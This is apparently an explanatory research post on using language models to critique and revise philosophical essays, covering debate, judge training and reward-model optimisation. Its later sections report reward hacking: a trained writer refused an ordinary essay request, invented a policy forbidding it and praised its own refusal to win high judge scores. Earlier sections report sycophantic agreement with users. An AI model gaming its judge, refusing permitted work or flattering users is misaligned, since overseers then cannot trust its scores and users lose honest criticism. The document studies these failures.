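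A critic may know that an argument has a false step without being able to say which step it is. The ancient paradox of the heap is a possible example. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. If 10,000 grains make a heap, then so do 9,999, and if 9,999 do, then so do 9,998. After 9,999 such steps, we reach the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Some philosophers think there is an exact number at which a heap stops being a heap, although nobody can know what it is. If they are right, one step is false, but a critic can't say which.

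A sound argument can have the same form. A certain bucket can hold 10,000 grains, and whenever it can hold some number of grains, it can hold one fewer, so it can hold a single grain. A judge who checked 100 random steps in each argument would probably find nothing wrong with either. The judge would have only a 1% chance of picking the false step in the heap argument, and even then that step would look just like the ones around it.

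The judge can still reject the heap argument because its conclusion is absurd, but that doesn't work when people disagree about the conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. No single replacement seems enough to end the person's consciousness, so the argument concludes that the person is still conscious when no neurons are left. The judge can't tell whether this argument is like the heap or like the bucket by checking individual steps.

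All the steps in these arguments have the same form, so a critic can at least attack the pattern. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to build arguments that have no such pattern. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and uses it to support the answer. The debater repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, they will soon have several plausible false claims to build on.

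Honest arguments can look just as fragile. If an argument has 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 74% sure that all of them are right (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw in it, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. An author can apply this to an essay by reducing the number of steps the conclusion depends on, or by giving separate arguments for it. A careful reader can check every step of most essays, but might not be able to do so for a model's book-length case for a position.

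*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules intended to improve debate. One debater breaks a problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to identify the false one. This is a theoretical result about formally defined problems. It doesn't help when the debate reaches a philosophical premise and the judge can't tell whether it is true.

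### Sycophancy

In a debate, one model is assigned to disagree, but a model that reads a user's own essay in an ordinary conversation may praise it instead. If the user says that the point about permission refutes Cohen, a sycophantic model might call this a powerful insight and suggest a clearer introduction. If the model does raise a good objection, it might withdraw the objection as soon as the user sounds annoyed.

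Researchers measure this in several ways. One test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model agrees with opinions that users express on philosophy, politics and language research. Another checks whether a model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise without challenging it. Accepting the premise is probably the most harmful of these in philosophy, because a model can make many detailed criticisms of an essay without questioning its central assumption. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

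Long conversations seem to make the problem worse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used exam questions that three models could reliably answer, then measured how often a user's wrong opinion changed their answers. All three changed their answers more often when the user expressed opinions over several rounds than after a single round.

This measure only works when the correct answers are known. If a model drops a philosophical objection after the user replies, the reply may have been a good one. Counting how often the model agrees with the user doesn't solve this, since the model may have agreed with the view anyway. A better test changes only the user's stated opinion and checks whether the model's answer changes. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt was worded to push them one way or the other.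 The shift was larger when the wording expressed more certainty.

Anyone can run a rough version of this test on an essay by telling one copy of a model that they accept the essay's main argument and another that they reject it. If the first copy finds only small problems and the second finds a fatal one, the user's opinion has probably affected at least one of the assessments. The fatal objection may still be good, so it needs checking.

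Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately and could backfire. Having the models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence.

Hiding authorship should also help, because the model has less to agree with if it isn't told that the user wrote the essay or what the user thinks of it. A user can start a new conversation and present the essay as someone else's submission. But this benefit is inferred from how sycophancy works, and describing the essay as a stranger's could make the model's criticism harsher without making it more accurate.

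A model asked for the strongest objection to a draft can't just approve it, so it may report a doubt that it would otherwise have left out. But it will produce an objection even to an excellent essay, so the existence of an objection is no longer evidence of a flaw. It makes sense to ask one copy for the strongest objection and then ask another whether the objection succeeds, without revealing where the objection came from.

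### When a model finds nothing wrong

Even a model that isn't sycophantic can miss problems in a draft. In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, one commenter described asking a model whether a piece of work lacks any key ideas. The commenter can usually check whether an idea the model names is really missing, but has no way to check that nothing is missing when the model answers that the work looks good. The commenter had seen models fail to mention an important confusion in work they were shown.

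The first stopping rule in the basic loop has this weakness, since it treats a round without new objections as a sign that the draft is finished. How much such a round tells the user depends on how often the critic catches real flaws. Suppose a draft has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the critic catches 60% of serious flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the draft is flawed is:

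(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

Three critics that each catch 60% of flaws would together miss only 6.4% of them if their misses were independent. For a draft with a 50% chance of containing a flaw, three clean reports would then lower that chance to about 6%, assuming the critics raise no false alarms. If all three tended to miss the same flaws, the chance would stay close to 29%, the figure after one clean report.

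A user can estimate what share of mistakes a critic catches by planting some in a good essay, such as a shift in the meaning of "freedom" halfway through the argument, and counting how many the critic finds. This works less well for missing ideas, which were the commenter's main concern. A user can delete a known objection from an essay and see whether the critic restores it, but this only tests for objections that philosophers have already thought of.

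A reply in the same discussion pointed out that other fields have a similar problem. A researcher who asks a model for a better design can test the designs it suggests, but can't test whether it overlooked a better one. A reasonable standard might be that the model raises important considerations about as often as a human expert would. That is probably the right comparison for essays too, because a human referee who finds nothing wrong with an essay hasn't shown that it is sound either.

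### Convincing a reader and being right

A draft that has survived several rounds of criticism is often more convincing, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. AI systems now seem to have that advantage, at least in text.

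*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who could choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters increased people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

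Quantity seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations across only 13 groups, so they don't prove that adding claims persuades people.

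Readers were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The participants were ordinary survey-takers having short conversations about policy, and philosophers reading an essay slowly would probably do better. But policy questions resemble conceptual ones more than code or logic puzzles do, because many have no answer key.

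LMCA's raters guard against this effect by giving no credit for failed arguments. A critique-and-revision loop can easily make it worse, since each surviving objection can prompt another paragraph of reply, which adds claims to the essay in every round. Users can limit this by comparing versions at the same length and asking for cuts as well as additions. They can also write down which premise changed their mind, then check it apart from the surrounding prose.

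## Training a judge and sorting drafts with it

Sampling a model many times produces more drafts and objections than most people want to read. An LLM judge can score them all, but untrained judges often give weak philosophical arguments high marks. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an attempt to correct this by training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on LMCA's expert ratings. After training, the judge's ranking of critiques was much closer to the experts' ranking. Its ability to pick out good drafts also depends on how many weak drafts it lets through and how many good ones there are.

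### Rating a critique in one step

To score a model on LMCA, researchers usually have it reason about each critique and give a rating several times, then average the ratings. This is slow, and the ratings vary from run to run. It also makes training harder, because teaching a model by example to reason its way to a rating would have required well-written reasoning for every critique. LMCA's raters left few comments, and writing out such reasoning takes an expert much more work than giving a score.

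The researchers therefore left the reasoning out and changed LMCA's standard prompt to ask for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, so it has a probability for each digit before it writes anything. The researchers rescaled these ten probabilities to add up to 1, then used them to calculate a weighted average of the digits. For example, if the model gives 6 a probability of 0.3, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the average is 6.9, or about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same critique always gets the same rating, and the only training data needed are the experts' scores.

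*JudgeMoE* (2026) calls this average the soft score, and the single most probable digit the hard score. The soft score can separate critiques that have the same hard score. For example, if 7 is the most probable digit for two critiques, but most of the remaining probability is on 8 for one and on 6 for the other, the first gets the higher soft score. In *ALMA* (2024), changing from whole-number scores to this kind of average raised a judge's result on RewardBench by 17 points.

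An average score also doesn't show how uncertain the judge is. A critique that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9 has the same average as one that is certain to get a 5. If the ten probabilities are available, it makes sense for a person to read the first critique, because its average score could be far too high or too low.

### Why the target covers several digits

The researchers left Qwen's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. For each large table of weights it modifies, the adapter adds the product of two narrow tables, here 16 numbers wide. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, this means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

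They also had to choose a training objective. If an expert's rating corresponds to the digit 7, the usual way to train a language model is to raise the probability of 7. *REAL* (2026) points out that this method treats all wrong digits as equally wrong, so a 6 is as bad as a 0.

Another option is to train only the model's average rating to match the expert's. But a model can get the right average from an absurd distribution. If the expert gives a critique a middling rating, the model could put half its probability on the lowest rating and half on the highest.

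The researchers avoided both problems by giving the model a target for all ten digits at once, in the shape of a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the curve has a standard deviation of one digit (a width chosen here for illustration), the target for a rating of 7 is about 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, 5% each for 5 and 9, and almost nothing for the rest. Writing q(d) for the target probability of digit d and p(d) for the model's probability, training minimises:

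loss = −Σ q(d) × log p(d), added up over the digits 0 to 9

The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A model that put 40% on 7 and the rest on 0 would have a very large loss, because it would give 6 and 8 almost no probability.

A spread-out target also suits the data because another careful rater might have given the same critique a 6. Training should therefore penalize the model only slightly for answering 6. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) had already used this kind of target to train models to estimate probabilities.

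### Results on new critiques

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. For each split, they trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on the critiques they had held back. They used LMCA's weighted pairwise error, where lower is better. (The public LMCA scores that Epoch AI reports are correlations, so they aren't comparable with these figures.)

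Training reduced the error on all five splits. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and had three ratings averaged, while the trained model gave its rating in one step.

This result is better than some earlier work suggests. *JudgeLRM* (2025) found that training judges on examples helped less on tasks where more of the cases required reasoning, and judging a philosophical objection seems to be such a task. Opus 4.8, which reasons before it answers, still had a clear lead.

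Three epochs were also too few. The researchers trained the model on one of the splits for twelve epochs and tested it on the original English critiques and on Mandarin translations.

| Training on split 4 | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the English error, even though it trained on 262 critiques instead of 343. The training set was smaller because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. The model's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It also did better on critiques it hadn't seen, although such a close fit often means that a model has memorised its examples. The result comes from one of five splits, so it needs repeating on the other four.

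Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. Before training, Qwen scored 29% of the weak model-written critiques in one test set at 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of the 58 that high, nor any of the 42 weak human-written ones.

The trained judge gave none of the 58 such critiques a high score, but the true rate of high scores could plausibly be anywhere up to about 5%. If it were 5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a sample of 58 (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05).

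A judge could also avoid overrating weak critiques by giving everything a lower score. The bell-curve target may encourage this, because a curve centred on 9, the top digit, can only spread downward. With a standard deviation of one digit, a model that matched the target perfectly would give a flawless critique an average of about 8.5, or 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1.5 digits, the average would be 0.90. The researchers don't report how many good critiques still scored at least 0.9. The judge also got better at ranking critiques, which lowering every score equally could not have achieved. Still, anyone who uses this judge should set the pass mark by checking how it scores objections they already know are good.

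The researchers conclude that models are "pretty under-elicited on conceptual reasoning". This seems plausible, since a few hundred ratings are probably too few to teach a model how to assess philosophical arguments from scratch. But the model could also have learned LMCA's conventions, such as giving almost no credit to generic complaints, or the habits of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. That would suit a user who wants LMCA's standard applied consistently, but it wouldn't make the model a better judge of philosophy in general.

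### Surface cues

The judge might also have learned to recognise a style. Style is a good clue to quality in LMCA, as Cooper and colleagues warned, so a judge would have improved on this dataset by simply marking down chatbot prose. Repeating the experiment on five splits doesn't rule this out, because all five contain the same pattern.

The researchers tested the judge on reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, and its ratings stayed very close to those it gave the original versions, so training taught it more than how to recognise particular phrases.

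Rewording the critiques had barely changed the untrained model's ratings either, which is some evidence that fluent phrasing didn't cause its mistakes. But the reworded critiques may have been just as fluent and confident as the originals, in which case the test didn't remove the suspected cause.

The results were less clear when critiques were translated into Mandarin, which changes the wording completely. After three epochs, the trained model did worse on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early, and point to the much lower Mandarin error on split 4 after twelve epochs. But that error had already improved after three epochs, so split 4 doesn't seem to be one of the splits where training had failed to carry over. Training for longer on those two splits would test this explanation better.

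Rewording and translation both preserve many features of a text, including its rough length, how many objections it makes and whether it describes a concrete case. The researchers accept that the judge could be relying on such features. Some of these features are also signs of quality, since a good objection often includes a concrete case. But it is a problem if the judge gives credit for a case unrelated to the position.

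Two further tests would help, and neither needs much new data. One is to train a second judge on the critiques without the positions. It couldn't tell whether an objection applies to its target, so if it did nearly as well as the first judge, surface cues would probably explain most of the improvement. The other is to ruin an argument by changing a single detail. The good Aunt Dahlia critique points out a hidden "ought" in the second premise. If someone edits it to place the "ought" in the first premise, the style and length hardly change, but the objection is now wrong. A judge that follows the argument should give the edited version a much lower rating.

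### Sorting a hundred objections

Suppose a user asks a model for 100 short objections to Cohen's argument that lack of money makes people less free. The judge learned to rate objections, so this is a fairer use of it than ranking whole essays. Assume, for illustration, that 10 of the 100 are good and the judge passes 9 of those.

Assume also that the other 90 are like the weak model-written critiques in the experiment. If the judge passes 29% of them, as untrained Qwen did with a pass mark of 0.9, about 26 weak objections pass along with the 9 good ones, so only about a quarter of those that pass are good. If the judge passes 5% of them, roughly the highest rate consistent with the result of 0 out of 58, between 4 and 5 weak objections pass, and two thirds of those that pass are good.

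The share also depends heavily on how many good objections there were at the start. In the table, the judge is still assumed to pass 90% of the good ones.

| Good objections among the 100 | Share of passes that are good, if 29% of weak ones pass | If 5% of weak ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 26% | 67% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% |

On a hard question, where very few of the objections are good, even the better judge passes mostly weak ones. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one of its solutions, and had people recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The share that were wrong rose from 28% when the model had needed two attempts to 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two LLM judges that rechecked solutions in the hardest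 group marked only 24% and 13% as wrong, so a second model may be a poor way to measure how often the first one is mistaken.

The judge is still useful if a person reads everything that passes. At ten minutes each, reading all 100 objections would take nearly 17 hours. In the example with 10 good objections, the untrained judge passes about 35, which take almost six hours to read, and the better judge passes 13 or 14, which take a little over two. But the judge also rejects one good objection, which might be an unusually original one, since the training data may contain nothing like it.

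The rates in this example could be wrong in either direction. Real batches contain many middling objections, and the judge will probably pass more of those than of the very weak ones. But LMCA includes some critiques chosen because LLM judges overrate them, so 29% may be too high for ordinary drafts. A user can get a better estimate by reading a random sample of 20 or 30 objections, including some that the judge rejected, without looking at the judge's scores.

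The user should repeat this check after changing the model that writes the drafts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of a stronger model's wrong mathematics answers than of a weaker model's when both had the same pass mark. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

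### More drafts and more judges

Asking for more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is good, but someone still has to find it. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a good draft when the user picks at random from those that pass. Let p be the chance that a draft is good, t the share of good drafts that pass and f the share of weak ones that pass. A draft then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and with N independent drafts:

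chance of picking a good draft = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first part, the share of passing drafts that are good, doesn't depend on N. The second part, the chance that at least one draft passes, approaches 1 as N grows. With the better judge from the example, the user's chance of getting a good draft is 9% with one draft, 51% with ten and 63% with twenty, but it never goes above 67%. With the untrained judge it never goes above 26%. Eventually the user gains more from a better judge than from more drafts.

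Several mediocre judges can replace one good judge only if they make different mistakes. If each of nine judges independently had a 30% chance of passing any weak draft, a majority vote would pass only about 10% of weak drafts. If the same 30% of weak drafts fooled every judge, the majority would still pass 30%. Asking the trained judge to rate a draft again doesn't help, because it always gives the same text the same rating.

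Iyengar found examples of both kinds in published data from eight LLM judges. On a set of mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote of nine randomly chosen judgements accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judgement, and the final results hardly changed. On difficult science questions, majority votes accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. With 64 candidate answers, they raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

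Nobody seems to have measured how much LLM judges' errors overlap on philosophical arguments. If the judges all overrate fluent prose, the result will be closer to the one for mathematics. Comparing several judges on LMCA's weak critiques would show how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why the top score is risky

A user who wants only one draft might take the one with the highest score. The score depends on both the draft's quality and the judge's error, so choosing the highest favours drafts the judge has overrated as well as good ones. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, the winner is still better than a typical draft, but on average by only half as much as its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse.

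Things get worse if some feature of weak drafts earns especially high scores. Suppose that out of every 100 drafts, the better judge still passes 9 good ones and 4.5 weak ones on average, but gives its highest mark to 1 good draft and 2 weak ones of these. The weak drafts with the highest mark might be the most fluent and confident. The table compares two ways of choosing a draft, and counts it as a failure if no draft passes.

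| Number of drafts | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that a random pick from those that pass is good | Chance that the top scorer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 53% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 67% | 35% |

When there are only a few drafts, the top scorer is often an ordinary good one. Among 100 drafts, at least one almost always gets the highest mark, and two thirds of the drafts with that mark are weak. The user is therefore less likely to choose a good draft from 100 than from 20. Using a judge's score as a training reward raises the same problem, because it pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

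The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have seen the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first improved and then declined as the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. When they subtracted a penalty from the score of each answer unlike those the scoring model was trained on, accuracy kept improving as the samples grew. A similar penalty might help with philosophical drafts, but it could also remove the most original ones.

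Choosing the answer with the highest score sometimes works well. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On the mathematics problems, choosing the top-scoring answer gave a success rate of 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions it gave only about 43%, worse than using a single LLM judgement. The result depends on how accurate a judge is at the top of its scale, which an average error rate doesn't measure. The 58 weak critiques in the fine-tuning experiment are too few to estimate it.

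The number of drafts worth generating depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. When accepting a bad program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them. A philosopher who reads a weak objection loses ten minutes, so it makes sense to generate many objections and read the ones that pass. Someone who plans to use the top-scoring objection without reading the others should generate fewer, because a mistake would do much more harm.

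## Training models to write better conceptual work

If nearly all of a model's drafts are weak, even a good judge has little to choose from, and it makes more sense to train the model to write better ones. Developers have done this for mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, but that method can't be applied directly to philosophy. *LM as RM* notes that it requires "gold" answers, which subjective tasks don't have. If a developer made one up, for example by rewarding every essay that agrees with Cohen about poverty and freedom, the model would learn to agree with Cohen, however badly it argued.

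Developers can instead train the model to imitate expert writing, reward it with scores from a judge trained on expert ratings, or reward it for meeting the criteria in a rubric. They can also train it on mathematics and code and hope the improvement carries over to conceptual work.

### What the training maximises

When developers use a reward, they usually adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

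objective = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt, and y is an essay that the model writes in response.
- r(x, y) is the reward, such as a judge's score. E means the average over many prompts and essays.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is the original model.
- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the original. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over essays the trained model writes, and is zero if the two models are identical.
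- β sets how heavily drifting counts against the reward.

In theory, optimal training multiplies each essay's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the essay's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the probability of an essay with a reward of 0.9 rises about 55-fold relative to that of an essay with a reward of 0.5. With β = 1, it rises only about 1.5-fold.

The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of text that judges score more reliably, at some cost to originality.

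In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and those with rewards above the group's average are made more likely. GRPO therefore reinforces the best essay in a bad group about as strongly as the best essay in a good one.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out over thousands of essays, but the bias doesn't. Judges may favour length, flattery or self-praise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias part of the score instead of the quality part.

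### Imitating expert writing

Imitation trains a model on prompts paired with essays by experts, and doesn't need a reward. At each point in an essay, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training raises the probability of the piece the expert wrote.

Carlsmith regards training on excellent human examples as a clear baseline for philosophy. He is especially interested in examples of people who had to apply a concept to a new case in practice, more than in the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. This seems sensible, because published papers usually leave out the failed definitions and abandoned replies that led to the final argument.

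Imitation also weights all text equally. An argument's key step may take up one sentence in a 5,000-word essay. A model can get much better at predicting the essay by learning the author's vocabulary and habits of organisation, without getting much better at finding such steps.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this method on philosophical essays. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes an entry by Chris Leong that favoured training AI systems to imitate people a lab considers wise. Linh Chi Nguyen, a competition judge and one of LMCA's raters, was not convinced that this was the best of the approaches Leong compared. A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on finished papers and another on the same philosophers' notes and revisions, then have experts rate new essays from both without knowing which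 copy wrote them.

### Using a judge's scores as the reward

A reward model trained on a limited number of expert ratings can score as many outputs as training needs. For conceptual work, researchers could train a model to write critiques, using scores from the judge trained on LMCA as the reward. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published such an experiment. Other groups would first need the LMCA data, which are not public, although Epoch AI says people can request access from Redwood Research.

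The closest evidence comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), a study of ordinary chatbot requests. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b instead of human experts to score answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges from Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scored examples. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

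The researchers then used each judge's scores to train three small models to write answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, and training lasted up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. This tests whether a model trained to score well with a small judge also scores well with gpt-oss-120b, the model that judge learned from.

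The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and the result of training writers against it.

| Judge | Agreement | How gpt-oss-120b scored the trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores fell as reward hacking set in |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
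| 8B, reasoning, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14B judge that gave immediate scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but gpt-oss-120b rated the writers trained with it much worse in the end. With larger judges of this kind, gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of the KL penalty with the 14B judge, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the writers hacked the reward in every case.

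### What the high-scoring writer had learned

Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well, but reading their answers showed that the scores were misleading. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama model, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refused, claiming that platform policy forbade the essay. It then wrote a line marking the end of its answer, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned essays of exactly this kind. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9.

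The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The judge was already instructed to give very low scores to text designed to win high ones. Rewriting the instructions to target this strategy didn't help either.

The same writer also fooled GPT-4.1, which judged pairs of answers on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. It scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on those. The writers trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

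The Llama model had clearly learned to get higher scores from the judge instead of writing better answers. It was also much smaller than the judge, so using a judge stronger than the writer isn't enough to prevent this. The models are now old for the field, and current judges might detect the problem. But the Llama model's scores rose quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment could have missed it.

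These results are discouraging for the judge trained on LMCA. Like the judges that led to falling scores, it gives its score without reasoning, and it learned from a few hundred critiques, compared with 164,000 examples in the study. Its base model is about twice the size of the study's largest judge, but in the study a larger judge only delayed the decline. LMCA also has few expert comments that could teach a judge to reason. Researchers could train the judge on a stronger model's reasoning instead, but it might then inherit that model's blind spots.

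### Scoring essays against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria for a particular prompt. An expert or a model writes the criteria and gives each a weight, and an LLM judge decides which ones an essay meets. A rubric for the essay on train tickets might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains Cohen's argument accurately | 2 |
| Identifies a premise it rejects and gives a reason to reject it | 4 |
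| Describes a case in which its view and Cohen's give different answers | 3 |
| Attributes to Cohen a claim that he rejects | −1 |

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward by adding up the weights of the good features present and the faults avoided (ignoring the minus signs), then dividing by the total of all the weights. An essay that explains Cohen correctly, rejects a premise for a reason and misattributes nothing, but gives no suitable case, scores (2 + 4 + 1) / 10 = 0.7.

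The researchers tested this method on medicine and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

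With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

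The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it left out something they could infer, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Training with a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This seems likely to happen in philosophy too, because it is much easier to write a criterion that requires an objection than one that describes what makes an essay insightful.

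Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that real improvement has stopped, one that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. During training, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking at about the point where real improvement stopped. It can help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric leaves out something important.

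Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes omitting random criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. If the people writing the rubric can't state a criterion for philosophical insight, none of these methods supplies one.

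### Reward hacking in a philosophical essay

People can easily spot an invented refusal policy, but a philosophical essay produced by reward hacking could look much more respectable. Suppose a model's essay on train tickets includes this passage before training.

> Cohen says that lack of money makes the woman unfree, because the guard will stop her. But the guard would also stop a rich woman whom the railway had banned. He would stop both women because they lack permission, and money is only the usual way to get it.

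The essay scores 0.7 under the example rubric because it explains Cohen and gives a reason to reject a premise, but doesn't say how his answer would differ in the new case. After training, the same part of the essay might read as follows.

> Cohen's premise that poverty exposes people to interference overlooks the deeper structure of permission. Consider a rich traveller and a poor traveller at the same station. Their situations differ in ways that his account cannot fully capture. Defenders of Cohen may reply that money reliably secures permission, but this important objection leaves the central argument intact.

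A careless judge could give this version full marks (1.0), up from 0.7, because it identifies a premise and a case and considers an objection. But the essay has become worse. It gives no reason to reject the premise, doesn't say what either view implies about the two travellers, and dismisses the objection without answering it. If it still explains Cohen accurately elsewhere, a careful reader would give it 0.3, crediting only that explanation and the absence of misattribution.

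Experts can expose this by rating essays from several stages of training. The numbers below are invented.

| Training step | Judge's average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The judge's scores are higher than the experts' from the start, but that alone is not reward hacking. As *Rubric Dropout* explains, a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount, so it can't make the stricter scores fall while the judge's rise. In this example, the training did some good by step 200 and harm after that, so the developers should go back to the version from step 200.

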